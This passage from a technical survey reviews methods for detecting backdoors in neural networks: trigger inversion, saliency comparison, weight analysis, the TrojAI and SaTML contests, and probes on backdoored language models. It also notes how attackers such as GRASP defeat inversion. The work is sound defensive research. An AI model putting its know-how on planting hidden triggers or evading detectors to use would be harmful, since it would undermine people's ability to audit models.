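A threshold of 2 can produce false alarms when there are many classes. If the mask sizes of a clean network followed a normal distribution, each class would have a 2.3% chance of falling that far below the centre, and the chance of at least one false alarm among 43 classes would be about 63%. Real mask sizes may not be normally distributed. In the one clean traffic-sign network that Huang and colleagues tested, the highest index was only 1.42.

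The search is also slow. On one graphics card, Neural Cleanse took 44 seconds for a digit classifier with ten classes and 557 seconds for a traffic-sign classifier with 43, about 13 seconds per class for the latter. At that rate, the 1,000 classes of ImageNet would take more than three and a half hours, and the larger photos would add to that. The search takes even longer if a trigger works only on images from one class, because the defender has to check each pair of source and target classes, of which there are 1,806 for a classifier with 43 classes.

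Reese and colleagues describe K-Arm, a faster version from a team at Purdue University. It works on one class at a time and favours classes whose masks are small or shrinking quickly. It makes some choices at random so that it doesn't drop the target class after a slow start. In one backdoored network, the target class's mask remained larger than many others until the fifth round of the search. K-Arm cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with Neural Cleanse and another inversion method, and was slightly more accurate.

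Other successors restrict the patterns that the search can return. *TABOR* (2019) reports that Neural Cleanse almost completely fails when the trigger's size, shape and location vary. *TABOR* adds penalties to the search, some inspired by explanation methods and others by rules of thumb, and a new measure of the recovered trigger's quality helps to reject false alarms. In tests with several datasets, networks and ways of planting the backdoor, it typically detected backdoors and restored triggers much better than Neural Cleanse. Huang and colleagues object that its four penalty terms leave the defender with too many settings to tune. Casper and colleagues later tested whether people could recognize the triggers it recovered.

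### Comparing the saliency maps of different classes

In NeuronInspect, Huang and colleagues look for a backdoor without reconstructing the trigger. They take clean images and compute a saliency map for every class the network can predict, including classes the image doesn't show. For a photo of a stop sign, one map shows which pixels would raise the logit for "speed limit" and another shows which would raise the logit for "yield". If one of these classes is the target of a backdoor, its map should highlight the place where the trigger would go, whatever the photo shows.

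Huang and colleagues compute the maps as input gradients, but set negative gradients to zero during the backward pass so that only evidence in favour of the class reaches the pixels. They call the result rectified saliency. The rule closely resembles guided backpropagation, whose maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomized the network's weights. This is a reason for caution, although NeuronInspect only requires the maps to differ between classes.

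A clean image may also reveal nothing about the trigger. Gu and colleagues found neurons in their backdoored networks that were active only when the trigger was present. A ReLU has a derivative of zero when its input is negative, so a completely inactive neuron passes no gradient back to the pixels. NeuronInspect can therefore work only if some of the neurons involved in the backdoor are at least weakly active on clean images.

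Huang and colleagues calculate three numbers from the maps of each class, and a low value of each suggests a target class.

- Sparseness, despite its name, is the sum of the map's absolute values, so it is low when little of the map is bright.
- Smoothness applies a Laplacian filter, which responds to abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and adds up the absolute values of the results. In one dimension, the rows (0, 4, 4, 4, 0) and (4, 0, 4, 0, 4) have the same total brightness of 12. If pixels beyond the edges count as 0, the first row scores 16 and the second scores 40, so a compact bright area scores lower than scattered dots.
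- Persistence turns the maps from several clean images into black-and-white masks and combines them with the exclusive-or operation. For two images, the result counts the pixels that are bright in one mask but not the other. The masks (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) score 2, and identical masks score 0.

With more than two images, the persistence formula no longer measures agreement exactly. Repeated exclusive-or marks a pixel if it is bright in an odd number of masks, so a pixel bright in two of four masks counts the same as one bright in all four.

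A weighted sum combines the three numbers, and the outlier test described above flags a class with an unusually low total. The weights were 0.1, 1 and 1 for digits and 1, 1 and 10 for traffic signs. A defender with a different kind of network would have to choose new weights without a known backdoor to check them against.

Huang and colleagues tested NeuronInspect on MNIST digits and German traffic signs, with triggers in 1% of the training images. On digits, the anomaly index was 1.77 for a clean network, 3.64 for a single-pixel trigger, and between 6.05 and 6.67 for square triggers two to four pixels wide. On traffic signs, they compared NeuronInspect with Neural Cleanse on 20 backdoored networks, using two trigger patterns, two positions and five sizes.

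| Trigger size (pixels) | Neural Cleanse, anomaly index | Neural Cleanse, target class found | NeuronInspect, anomaly index | NeuronInspect, target class found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 2.43–2.82 | 4 of 4 | 3.04–3.21 | 4 of 4 |
| 8 × 8 | 2.59–2.97 | 4 of 4 | 3.75–4.03 | 4 of 4 |
| 10 × 10 | 2.11–2.88 | 4 of 4 | 3.79–4.02 | 4 of 4 |
| 12 × 12 | 1.77–2.44 | 1 of 4 | 3.67–3.80 | 4 of 4 |
| 14 × 14 | 1.42–1.89 | 0 of 4 | 3.54–3.66 | 4 of 4 |

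Neural Cleanse found every trigger up to 10 × 10 pixels, in both positions, which is much better than *TABOR* suggests. It failed on large triggers, as expected from its size penalty. For two of the 12 × 12 triggers it flagged only the wrong classes, which could mislead a defender more than finding nothing. NeuronInspect identified the right class every time, without false alarms, and took less than a tenth as long.

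NeuronInspect also found a faint trigger spread over the whole image, though with an index of only 2.24. Neural Cleanse missed it, with an index of 1.44. When several triggers in different corners led to the same class, both methods found that class, but Neural Cleanse's index fell sharply as the number of triggers grew.

On one traffic-sign network, the most useful of the three measurements was persistence, which is how little the map changes from photo to photo. Persistence alone scored 2.9 and found the target class, but it also flagged two classes that were not targets. Sparseness alone scored 1.73 and smoothness alone 1.36, so neither detected the backdoor. All three together scored 4.03 and flagged only the target.

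This is good evidence that the saliency maps of these networks contain traces of the trigger. It is much weaker evidence about false alarms, because the results include only one clean network for each dataset. The target was always class 5 for digits and class 20 for traffic signs, so the tests don't show whether some target classes are harder to identify than others.

### Synthesizing one picture for each class

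*Rethinking interpretation* (Akhtar and Jalwana, 2023) argues that ordinary saliency maps cannot identify a backdoor when nobody knows which inputs contain the trigger. NeuronInspect is a counterexample, at least for small networks. Akhtar and Jalwana's method, input-agnostic saliency mapping, produces one picture of what the network associates with a class. It is closer to feature synthesis than to a saliency map, despite its name, because it doesn't score the pixels of any photo.

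The method searches for a single picture $\nu$ that moves many different images towards the class when subtracted from them:

$$\min_\nu\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[L(f(x-\nu),\, c)\big], \qquad \lVert \nu \rVert_2 \le 30.$$

The search starts with a black picture. At each step, it takes 128 images, subtracts the current picture from each, and averages the gradients of the network's error for class $c$. It then tries a step along the average gradient and one in the opposite direction, keeps whichever makes the network favour the class more, and scales the picture down if it exceeds the limit. Akhtar and Jalwana find that the limit encourages recognizable shapes, because the search can no longer succeed by making a few values extremely large.

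After 650 steps, a refinement stage removes noise by feeding the picture to the network and suppressing the parts that produce little activity in the convolutional layers. The whole cycle then runs a second time.

Unlike Neural Cleanse, which penalizes the size of the altered area, this search can change every pixel, so it can show the ordinary features of a class as well as a trigger. On clean ImageNet networks, the pictures it produced contained patterns that people could relate to the class, and other networks usually recognized the class too. On a score with a maximum of 1, pictures made from VGG-16 scored 0.99 on VGG-16, 0.71 on ResNet-50 and 0.81 on DenseNet-121.

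Akhtar and Jalwana then trained three VGG-16 networks on ImageNet with backdoors that responded to visible triggers. The pictures for the target classes contained recognizable traces of the triggers. In one network, the trigger was the Nike logo and the target class was "castle", and the pictures of a castle also contained shapes from the logo.

The evidence consists of these example pictures, without a detection rate or a count of false alarms. The examples come from classes the researchers already knew were targets, whereas a buyer would have to inspect every class. Producing one picture for VGG-16 takes about 19 minutes on a powerful graphics card, so the 1,000 ImageNet classes would take around 13 days, and someone would have to look at all the pictures. The method is more practical for examining a class that another detector has flagged.

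### What TrojAI's contests found

In the TrojAI contests, teams could study a set of training networks, some clean and some backdoored. The organizers then ran each team's detector on networks the team had never seen. These tests measure false alarms as well as detections.

SRI International, a research institute, developed a detector that uses attributions directly, but for game-playing agents instead of image classifiers. It computes the derivatives of each action's score, and of the agent's estimate of future reward, with respect to the input. A small neural network learns to tell the attributions of clean agents from those of backdoored ones. In one game, a clean agent had negative attributions that discouraged it from stepping into lava, and a backdoored agent had none. The detector's AUC for ranking backdoored models above clean ones was 0.99 for that game and, without retuning, 0.98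 for a version with randomized layouts.

For image classifiers, SRI used trigger inversion and an analysis of neurons. TopoTrigger, its inversion method, favours patterns with few separate pieces, since a real sticker is usually in one piece and an adversarial perturbation is often scattered. It runs several times and penalizes candidates that resemble earlier ones, which helps when the target class is unknown. Another neural network then uses the candidates' shape, colour and effectiveness to predict whether the classifier has a backdoor. TopoTrojanDetection, the neuron analysis, looks for groups of neurons that fire together. In backdoored networks, it found unusual loops that connect shallow layers directly with deep ones.

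The table gives the AUC of trigger inversion in the image-classification rounds. A dash means that Reese and colleagues list no inversion result for that team.

| Round | Purdue | SRI | Indiana University Bloomington |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 0.91 | – | – |
| August 2020 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| December 2020 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| February 2021 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| September 2022 | – | 0.86 | – |

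A detector with an AUC of 0.9 is useful for deciding which networks to examine first, but not accurate enough to certify a network as clean. Given a random pair of one clean and one backdoored network, it rates the clean one as more suspicious about one time in ten.

Many false alarms come from clean networks with natural trojans, accidental weaknesses that behave like planted triggers. The Purdue team built Ex-Ray to reduce these false alarms. After an inversion method finds a pattern that turns one class into another, Ex-Ray compares the neurons that the pattern affects with those that normally distinguish the two classes. If they are largely the same, it treats the pattern as an ordinary feature of the target class. Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%, and of three inversion methods by 2% to 41% overall.

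The Purdue team also extended inversion to triggers that aren't compact. FeatureRE searches in the network's internal features as well as in the pixels, so it can detect triggers that change an image's style. Its detection accuracy was 93% in tests that included patch triggers and warped images.

Reese and colleagues list several weaknesses of trigger inversion. It relies on the trigger being consistent and small, at least in the network's features, and can work poorly when several triggers lead to the same class. An attacker can also prepare for it. A technique called GRASP changes how quickly the network's output varies around triggered images, and defeated gradient-based inversion without making the backdoor less effective.

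### Reading the weights instead

Weight analysis, the other main approach in TrojAI, needs no images and usually produces no explanation. It summarizes each network by statistics of its weights, such as their average, spread and largest values, and trains a classifier on many networks known to be clean or backdoored.

One version uses only the final layer's weights, which have one row per class. Both the trigger's features and the class's ordinary features must raise the target class's score, so its row often contains an unusual number of large positive weights. Dixon's Q-test checks whether the largest row sum is an outlier by dividing its distance from the nearest other sum by the full range. If the sums for nine classes range from 10 to 11 and the tenth is 15, the result is 4/5, or 0.8. If the tenth is 11.2, the result is 0.2/1.2, or about 0.17.

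A more general version treats every weight as a separate feature, selects the 1,000 that best distinguish clean from backdoored networks in training, and fits a linear classifier. Three rounds allow comparison with trigger inversion.

| Round | Task | Linear weight analysis, AUC | Best listed trigger inversion, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Object detection | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| September 2022 | Image classification | 0.99 | 0.86 |
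| February 2023 | Object detection | 0.52 | 0.93 |

Weight analysis was clearly better in the image-classification round, but close to guessing in the last one. Its results depend partly on how the networks were trained. Networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model have comparable weights, so an unusual change is easy to see. In networks trained from different random starting points, the order of the neurons is arbitrary, so the thousandth weight in one network has no relation to the thousandth in another.

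On networks with random starting points, the linear method had an AUC of 0.54 for MNIST and 0.71 for CIFAR-10. Sorting the weights within each layer by size, which removes their arbitrary order, raised the AUC to 0.87 and 1.0. Sorting also discards information about position, and it did not improve results in the September 2022 round.

Weight analysis is harder on larger networks because an attacker can spread a backdoor over many small changes. Reese and colleagues found that, for a fixed dataset and trigger type, detection became less accurate as the networks grew. They caution that the networks also differed in architecture, and that larger networks have more features, so the detector needs more training examples. They report that trigger inversion held up better in the later rounds, which had larger models.

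The choice between weight analysis and trigger inversion also depends on what the defender plans to do with a positive result. Weight analysis is quick once someone has trained the detector, but it gives only a probability that the network is backdoored. Trigger inversion takes much longer but may return a pattern that the defender can paste onto clean images to see whether the labels change. Some TrojAI teams suggest screening many networks with weight analysis and checking the suspicious ones with inversion.

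### Detectors on unfamiliar networks

Detectors that scored well in one TrojAI round often did not score well in the next, even when the task was still image classification. The organizers ran the detectors submitted in August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021 on the networks from all three rounds.

The Purdue group's August detectors did well on the August networks, badly on the December ones, though slightly less so than others, and poorly on the February ones. Another team's December detector also did well only on the networks from its own round. SRI's February detectors did well on the February networks but did not transfer well to the earlier rounds. The Purdue group improved over time, and some of its February detectors did well on the August networks and reasonably well on the December ones.

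Part of the problem was overfitting. The Purdue group's first submission in the February round was weak. Its next three performed very well on the training networks but poorly on unseen ones. The submission after those did worse on the training networks but better on unseen ones.

In a later analysis of many detectors, Reese and colleagues found that changes in the learning rate, the number of training epochs or the type of trigger mattered a great deal, while changes in architecture or source data often made little difference. This is a problem for a buyer, who can see a network's architecture but seldom knows how it was trained and never knows what the trigger might be.

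Moving from images to language was even harder. The general idea of a method often still applied, but the teams needed substantial work to adapt it. High scores on game-playing agents are therefore weak evidence that SRI's attribution detector would work equally well on photos.

### Comparing a network with its previous version

Some defenders do have a clean network for comparison, because they trained an earlier version themselves before updating it with data they don't fully trust. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (Pasini, Kim and Tonella, 2026) introduces MIST, a detector designed for this case that doesn't use saliency maps or try to reconstruct a trigger.

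MIST runs clean images through the network and records the values that enter the activation functions in each layer. A histogram of these values is the layer's spectrum. To learn how much a harmless update changes the spectra, MIST repeatedly trains a network on trusted data and fine-tunes it on more trusted data. It then compares the change caused by the new update with these harmless changes.

If $d$ is the list of changes in the new update, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the harmless changes, the comparison uses the squared Mahalanobis distance:

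$$D^2 = (d-\mu)^T\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(d-\mu).$$

The covariance matters because the layers of a network tend to change together. Suppose the changes that harmless updates make to two layers have a correlation of 0.9. An update that moves both layers two standard deviations above their averages has a $D^2$ of about 4. If it moves one layer two standard deviations above its average and the other layer two below, $D^2$ is 80. The individual changes are equally large in both cases, but harmless updates hardly ever produce the second combination. MIST flags an update if the distance exceeds a threshold.

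In tests on four datasets and eight attacks, MIST had an average accuracy of 0.95 after one update and 0.89 after several, as harmless changes accumulated. Pasini and colleagues report that after one update it was more accurate than Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and ABS (an inversion method that first stimulates individual neurons). Unlike the other three methods, MIST uses a trusted earlier version of the network, which gives it an advantage in this comparison.

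MIST makes no assumption about the trigger's shape, size or location, so it avoids the main weakness of trigger inversion. But it needs a trusted earlier version of the network for comparison, which someone who downloads a network from a stranger doesn't have. Its warnings also don't identify the target class or show what the trigger looks like.

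## Can people identify a hidden trigger from synthesized images?

Trigger inversion can give a defender a pattern that reliably changes a network's labels but looks like coloured noise. The defender then knows that the network has a weakness, but not which real objects might set it off. Reese and colleagues point out that recovered triggers often lack identifiable features or combine several in an unrecognizable way, which makes debugging and repair difficult. Some feature-synthesis tools try to produce images that a person can identify. A defender who recognizes a fork in such an image can test the network on photos of real forks and look for mislabelled forks in the training data.

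### Searching for an image that raises a class score

Training adjusts a network's weights to suit a set of images. Feature synthesis keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image. The simplest version starts from random noise and repeats four steps:

1. Shift, rotate or resize the image slightly, at random.
2. Run it through the network and record the logit of the target class $c$.
3. Compute the input gradient of that logit.
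4. Move each pixel a small distance in the direction that raises the logit.

The search as a whole solves

$$\max_x\; \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[S_c(\tau(x))\big] - \lambda R(x),$$

where $\tau$ is the random transformation and $R$ is a penalty weighted by $\lambda$. A common penalty is total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. The row (0, 1, 0, 1) has a total variation of 3 and the row (0, 0, 1, 1) has 1, so the penalty discourages speckle.

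The transformations steer the search away from patterns that work only in one exact position, such as many adversarial perturbations. Suppose part of the logit is a weighted sum of four pixels with weights 1, −1, 1 and −1. The row (1, 0, 1, 0) adds 2 to the logit, but after a shift of one pixel it becomes (0, 1, 0, 1) and subtracts 2. If both positions are equally likely, the average gain is zero. With weights of 1, 1, 1 and 1, a solid bar adds 4 in its original position and 3 after the shift. Its average gain is 3.5, so the search moves toward the bar.

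An image that maximizes a class score on its own may show nothing but the ordinary features of the class. If a smiley face triggers the label "bullfrog", the optimizer can still reach a high score by drawing a frog. Other tools therefore optimize a patch $p$ and paste it into photos of other things, as an attacker would:

$$\max_p\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\tau}\big[\log P_c(\mathrm{paste}(x, \tau(p)))\big] - \lambda R(p).$$

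The "toaster" sticker was made by searching for a patch that causes a classifier to output a chosen class. When that class is "frog", the search may produce a small picture of a frog instead of the hidden trigger, so some tools penalize patches that resemble the target class.

### Pixels, waves and image generators

In a pixel-based search, the optimizer can change every pixel independently, so it can produce any image, including noise that affects the network but means nothing to a person.

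A Fourier version describes the image as a sum of waves, from broad changes in brightness to fine stripes, and adjusts the strength and position of each wave. It can also produce any image, but each adjustment affects the whole picture, and the optimizer can take larger steps for broad waves than for fine ones. A related version uses a pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its coordinates, and the optimizer adjusts this network's weights. Neighbouring pixels have similar coordinates, so they usually get similar colours.

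Generator-based versions start with a trained image generator $G$, such as BigGAN, which turns a list of numbers $z$ into a realistic picture. The optimizer changes $z$, or the activations inside the generator, instead of the pixels. If $p = G(z)$, the chain rule carries the gradient back from the classifier through the generator:

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial z} = \left(\frac{\partial G}{\partial z}\right)^{T}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial p}.$$

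If one number in $z$ controls how striped an animal's fur looks, changing it alters thousands of pixels together, and the result still looks like fur. Limiting synthesis to natural-looking images makes them easier to recognize, but it may also exclude an unusual trigger, or produce a sensible-looking picture whose recognizable content isn't what causes the classifier's output.

Patches made in this way are called robust feature-level adversaries. They change features that people can perceive, such as markings or textures, and keep working in different photos and positions. Casper, Nadeau and Kreiman introduced them in 2021 as attacks and as a way to study networks. The three researchers also added penalties that make a patch look like something other than its target class.

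### Twelve triggers in one network

In their main experiment of 2023, Casper and colleagues tested whether people could recognize triggers from synthesized images. They fine-tuned an ImageNet ResNet-50 for two epochs on data with twelve triggers of three kinds:

- The patches showed a smiley emoji, a clownfish, a green star and a strawberry. Each appeared in one of every 3,000 training images, at a random position.
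- The styles were those of a jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans and wood grain. A style-transfer algorithm repainted whole photos, again one in 3,000 for each trigger.
- The natural objects were a fork, an apple, a sandwich and a donut. For these, the researchers left the photos as they were. A pretrained detector found photos that already contained the object, and the researchers changed the labels of about one in 1,500.

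ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photos, so one in 3,000 is roughly 430 photos and one in 1,500 is roughly 850. Accuracy on clean photos fell by 2.9 percentage points.

Half of the patches and styles worked on photos of any class, and the others worked on only one. The green star, for instance, made the classifier label wallets as orangutans. To keep the star from affecting other classes, Casper and colleagues also put it on photos of those classes and left their labels correct. The triggers had attack success rates of 92% to 98% for patches, 82% to 100% for styles and 31% to 43% for objects.

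Although the objects were the weakest triggers, Casper and colleagues think they may be the most realistic. A network that learns to label any photo with a fork as a cicada is much like an ordinary ImageNet network that learns to associate forks with food.

### What 1,000 participants recognized

The study compared nine tools. Four were forms of feature visualization, which used either Fourier waves or a CPPN and maximized either the target class's logit or single neurons in the layer before the logits. To choose those neurons, the researchers doubled each one's activation and kept the ten that raised the target's logit most. The other tools were TABOR, ordinary adversarial patches, robust feature-level adversaries, and two new variants of those adversaries. One variant fine-tunes the generator so that it can produce many different patches. The other, SNAFUE, searches for natural images that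 affect the network in the same way as synthesized patches.

Each tool produced 100 images for each trigger, and the researchers kept the ten that best achieved the tool's objective. They divided 1,000 participants into ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw the images from one tool, and the tenth saw those from all nine. For each trigger, participants chose from eight answers, including wrong ones similar to the correct one in colour or meaning. The researchers discarded the responses of anyone who failed a separate attention check.

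The best single tool led to the right answer 49% of the time, against 12.5% for random guessing. Some of the right answers must have been guesses. If a share $r$ of answers came from real recognition and the rest were random, then

$$r + \frac{1-r}{8} = 0.49,$$

which gives $r \approx 0.42$. This is only a rough correction, because people who see a useless picture may not guess at random. TABOR's pictures looked like noise, but Casper and colleagues suspect that the noise sometimes resembled the right answer slightly more than the wrong ones.

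The best methods were SNAFUE, the CPPN version that maximized the target logit, and both versions of robust feature-level adversaries. TABOR and the Fourier versions showed no convincing success. Visualizing single neurons worked less well than visualizing the target logit, probably because a trigger activates a combination of neurons, each of which also responds to unrelated features.

No tool reliably helped people recognize the style triggers, although these changed labels as dependably as the patch triggers did. This may be because a style has no outline of its own, and people usually describe a picture by naming the objects in it.

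Participants who saw images from all nine tools did best overall, but their lead was not statistically significant. With 100 people in a group, the standard error for one trigger is up to five percentage points. Casper and colleagues still recommend combining tools, since each worked on some triggers but not others, in ways that were hard to predict.

They also tried replacing the participants with CLIP, which measured how similar a tool's images were to each of the eight answers. They multiplied the similarities by a constant and applied a softmax to get probabilities. People did better than CLIP and were more consistent. The size of the gap is hard to interpret because CLIP's probabilities depend on the constant. If the right answer has a similarity of 0.28 and the other seven have 0.25, a constant of 100 gives the right answer a probability of 74%, and a constant of 10 gives it 16%.

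Casper and colleagues conclude that feature synthesis does "more with less" because, unlike the saliency methods, it wasn't given photos that already contained the trigger. But the scores aren't comparable, since saliency maps were scored on their overlap with a patch and synthesized images on whether people picked the right answer.

The tools started with the correct target class, as in Akhtar and Jalwana's demonstrations. For a trigger that worked on only one class, the tools also used photos of that class. A buyer without this information would have to inspect 10,000 images, at ten per class, and would have no list of possible answers.

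### The 2024 competition

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest on the same network, with 49% as the score to beat. According to the organizers' page, MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, each team submitted its code and ten images or captions for every trigger, and the organizers planned to test each entry on 100 people. The top prize was $4,000.

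An entry called RFLA-Gen2 came first and set a new record, so its score was above 49%. Feature Embeddings Using Diffusion (FEUD) came second, ahead of TextCAVs and Prototype Generation.

Prototype Generation, by Arush Tagade and Jessica Rumbelow, changes pixels directly, with random transformations and only a light penalty on fine detail. Tagade and Rumbelow wanted to avoid images that look sensible because of the method's restrictions rather than what the network has learned. They also rewarded variety among the images, hoping that some would show the trigger. In their tests, maximizing the logit produced mostly the strong natural features of the class and hid subtler ones. They switched to an objective based on cosine similarity, but the natural features still tended to dominate. They warn that the method may be hard to use to find triggers at scale.

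FEUD redraws a recovered trigger to make it easier to recognize. It first optimizes a patch that makes the classifier predict the target class. The optimization penalizes fine speckle and resemblance to the target class, and it favors high contrast. The code by Moore and Shriver requires five pictures showing the salient features of the target class, so that the search can move away from them. A program based on CLIP then writes a description of the patch, and a diffusion model uses the description and the original patch to redraw it.

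Reese and colleagues give the description and the recognition rate for each of the twelve triggers.

| Trigger | Kind | Target class | Attack success (%) | FEUD's description, shortened | Participants correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji | Patch | Bullfrog | 95.8 | Yellow object with a face | 82 |
| Clownfish | Patch | Albatross | 93.3 | Clownfish in the water | 92 |
| Green star | Patch | Orangutan | 98.0 | Green star-shaped object | 45 |
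| Strawberry | Patch | Goose | 92.0 | Fruit with a bite taken out | 17 |
| Jaguar | Style | Vizsla (a dog breed) | 98.1 | Dog in the grass with a toy | 13 |
| Elephant skin | Style | Ice cream | 100 | Plate of food with a banana | 5 |
| Jellybeans | Style | Ruler | 96.0 | Dog in a basket with a cake | 27 |
| Wood grain | Style | Capuchin monkey | 82.0 | Birds on a tree branch | 5 |
| Fork | Object | Cicada | 30.8 | Fork on a plate | 85 |
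| Apple | Object | Bucket | 38.7 | Someone holding a blue and green object | 3 |
| Sandwich | Object | Mobile phone | 37.2 | Hamburger with lettuce and tomato | 88 |
| Donut | Object | Spoonbill | 42.8 | Three donuts in a bag | 76 |

The average recognition rate is 45%, which is below the 2023 record even though FEUD placed second. Participants recognized 59% of the patches and 63% of the objects, but only 12.5% of the styles, the rate expected from random guessing. Attack success poorly predicts how recognizable a trigger will be. The elephant skin trigger worked every time and almost nobody identified it, while the fork trigger worked less than a third of the time and 85% of participants identified it.

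Some of the failures show how redrawing can mislead a defender. For the jaguar style, the program described a dog, and the target class was a breed of dog, so the patch had probably kept features of the target despite the penalty. Once the diffusion model turns a vague pattern into a clear picture of a dog, a defender may trust it too much. Only 3% of participants chose the apple, well below the 12.5% expected from guessing, so those images apparently led people towards a wrong answer.

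Because results vary so widely between triggers, an average over twelve of them is also imprecise. If these triggers were a random sample of many possible ones, the standard error of FEUD's average would be about 11 percentage points, and a different twelve could easily produce a score of 35% or 55%. Comparisons between tools tested on the same twelve triggers are more reliable, but the ranking might still change with other triggers.

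### Comparing the suspect network with a clean one

TextCAVs produces words instead of images. It builds on concept activation vectors, a method from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). To find the vector for "striped", an analyst collects photos of striped things and random photos, runs both sets through the network, and records the activations in one layer. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept vector $v$ is perpendicular to the boundary between them and points towards the striped examples.

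The analyst can then estimate how much the class score would rise if the activations $h$ moved a little in the direction of the concept:

$$s = \nabla_h S_c \cdot v.$$

If the gradient is (0.5, −0.2) and the concept vector is (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14, so a little more of the concept would raise the score.

Collecting labelled photos for every concept is expensive, especially in medicine. In *TextCAVs*, Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024) replace the photos with CLIP's representation of a word or phrase. They train a linear layer to convert these representations into the activations of the network under study. After that, testing a new concept requires only its name. In early tests on ImageNet and chest X-rays, the explanations were reasonable, and the researchers could use them for debugging.

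The words with the highest sensitivity usually describe ordinary features of the class, so Angus Nicolson's competition entry also measured the sensitivities of a clean ImageNet network and ranked the concepts by the difference. A made-up example for the class "cicada" shows why this helps:

| Concept | Suspect network | Clean network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insect wing | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
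| Leaf | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Fork | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.33 |

"Fork" comes last in the suspect network's own ranking but first when ranked by the difference.

This version of the method requires a clean network that recognizes the same classes. For ImageNet, anyone can download one, but a company that buys a custom classifier for traffic signs or X-rays may have nothing similar. Without a clean network, an expert can still test concepts by hand and discard those that naturally belong to the class. The method also depends on CLIP representing the concept well and the concept being in the list of words. Nicolson had a language model list words related to each ImageNet class, but such a list could easily omit an unusual logo or an abstract pattern.

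RFLA-Gen2, by Jieun Yun and colleagues, also uses a clean network. It fine-tunes BigGAN to produce patches that cause the target label without resembling the target class, and compares the predictions of the backdoored and clean networks. The comparison works because planting a trigger can affect related classes. For example, a network trained to label forks as cicadas might also confuse spatulas with cicadas. For natural objects, Yun and colleagues checked whether the network's label for a generated patch was one of these newly confused classes. They chose the best patches from several training runs.

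### The four secret triggers

The network also contained four natural-object triggers that the 2023 study had not revealed. MIT CSAIL offered $1,000 for each, split among everyone who found it. Entrants could use any method but had one guess per trigger. Only the triggers were secret, so the entrants apparently knew the target classes. The table lists their guesses, with the wrong ones in italics.

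| Entry | Spoon (target: lawn mower) | Carrot (target: drum) | Chair (target: coho salmon) | Potted plant (target: punching bag) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| FEUD | Spoon | *Basket* | Chair | Potted plant |
| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | *Christmas tree* |
| SNAFUE | Spoon | *Barrel* | *White dog* | *Boxing gloves* |

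RFLA-Gen2 and TextCAVs, the two entries that found all four, were also the two that compared the suspect network with a clean one. The comparison may have helped by removing ordinary features of the target classes, which a clean network would also respond to. SNAFUE's wrong guesses probably came from such features, since boxing gloves naturally go with a punching bag and a barrel looks rather like a drum.

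These results are more encouraging than the 49% in the 2023 study, because the entrants had no multiple-choice answers and the secret triggers were weak, with attack success rates of 18% to 40%. But the entrants were specialists who could experiment for months, while the survey participants saw a fixed set of images once. TextCAVs found all four secret triggers even though it came third in the survey, so a tool that works well for an expert may not produce the most helpful images or captions for someone who sees only its output.

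In the competition report, Casper and colleagues conclude that several methods can now help people find the patches and natural objects, but that styles are still hard to find. They don't know whether better tools would solve this, or whether survey participants would struggle to recognize style triggers even with better tools.

Both tests used the same network, and their results may not carry over to weaknesses that nobody planted. Casper and colleagues note in the 2023 study that poisoning usually creates a strong link between trigger and label, so real flaws may be much harder to find. A poor score is also inconclusive, because the results may depend on the choice of triggers and the survey's design. The triggers were meant to be easy for the public to recognize, whereas an attacker would have reason to choose one that is hard to recognize.

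### Looking for a trigger in the activations

A defender might also look for a trigger in a network's activations, without synthesizing an image of it. Reese and colleagues report two such experiments, both on language models.

One experiment used sparse autoencoders. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so a sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild a layer's activations $h$ from a much longer list of features $a$, most of them zero for any given input. A typical training objective is

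$$\min\; \lVert h - Da \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |a_i|,$$

where $D$ converts the features back into activations. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognizable idea, and one of them might represent the trigger.

The researchers trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features for each of the twelve layers in both a clean question-answering model and one backdoored with the trigger word "playfully". Many features had a clear theme, such as quantities or music. The researchers then used intersection over union to measure how much the sets of active features overlapped for texts with and without the trigger. A trigger feature should lower this overlap in the backdoored model but not in the clean one. They used a harmless word, "talkative", as a control.

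In several layers, the overlap was lower in the backdoored model. But it was also lower when the researchers compared harmless texts, so they could not attribute the difference to the trigger. They don't rule out that an autoencoder could learn a trigger feature, and they suggest using knowledge of the backdoor during training to focus it on that behaviour.

The other experiment used linear probes, which are similar to concept vectors. The researchers averaged a layer's activations over inputs that set off the backdoor, did the same for inputs that did not, and took the difference as the trigger's direction. They tested probes on the first 40 models of a larger set. At the best layer for each trigger, the probes separated the two kinds of input with an average AUC of 0.935, and most probes improved little after the fourth layer. The average was 0.998 when training had always placed the attacker's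 response immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 when the response could appear anywhere later in the text.

Training a probe requires many examples that contain the trigger. A defender can therefore use a probe to help find where a known backdoor acts inside a network, but a buyer can't use one to find out what an unknown trigger looks like.

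## Can explanations find weaknesses that nobody planted?

A classifier can learn something like a backdoor from ordinary training data. If most photos of cows show them on grass, a network can reduce its error by associating grass with the label "cow". The grass is then a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of the animal. Test photos from the same collection usually have the same backgrounds, so relying on grass doesn't lower the measured accuracy.

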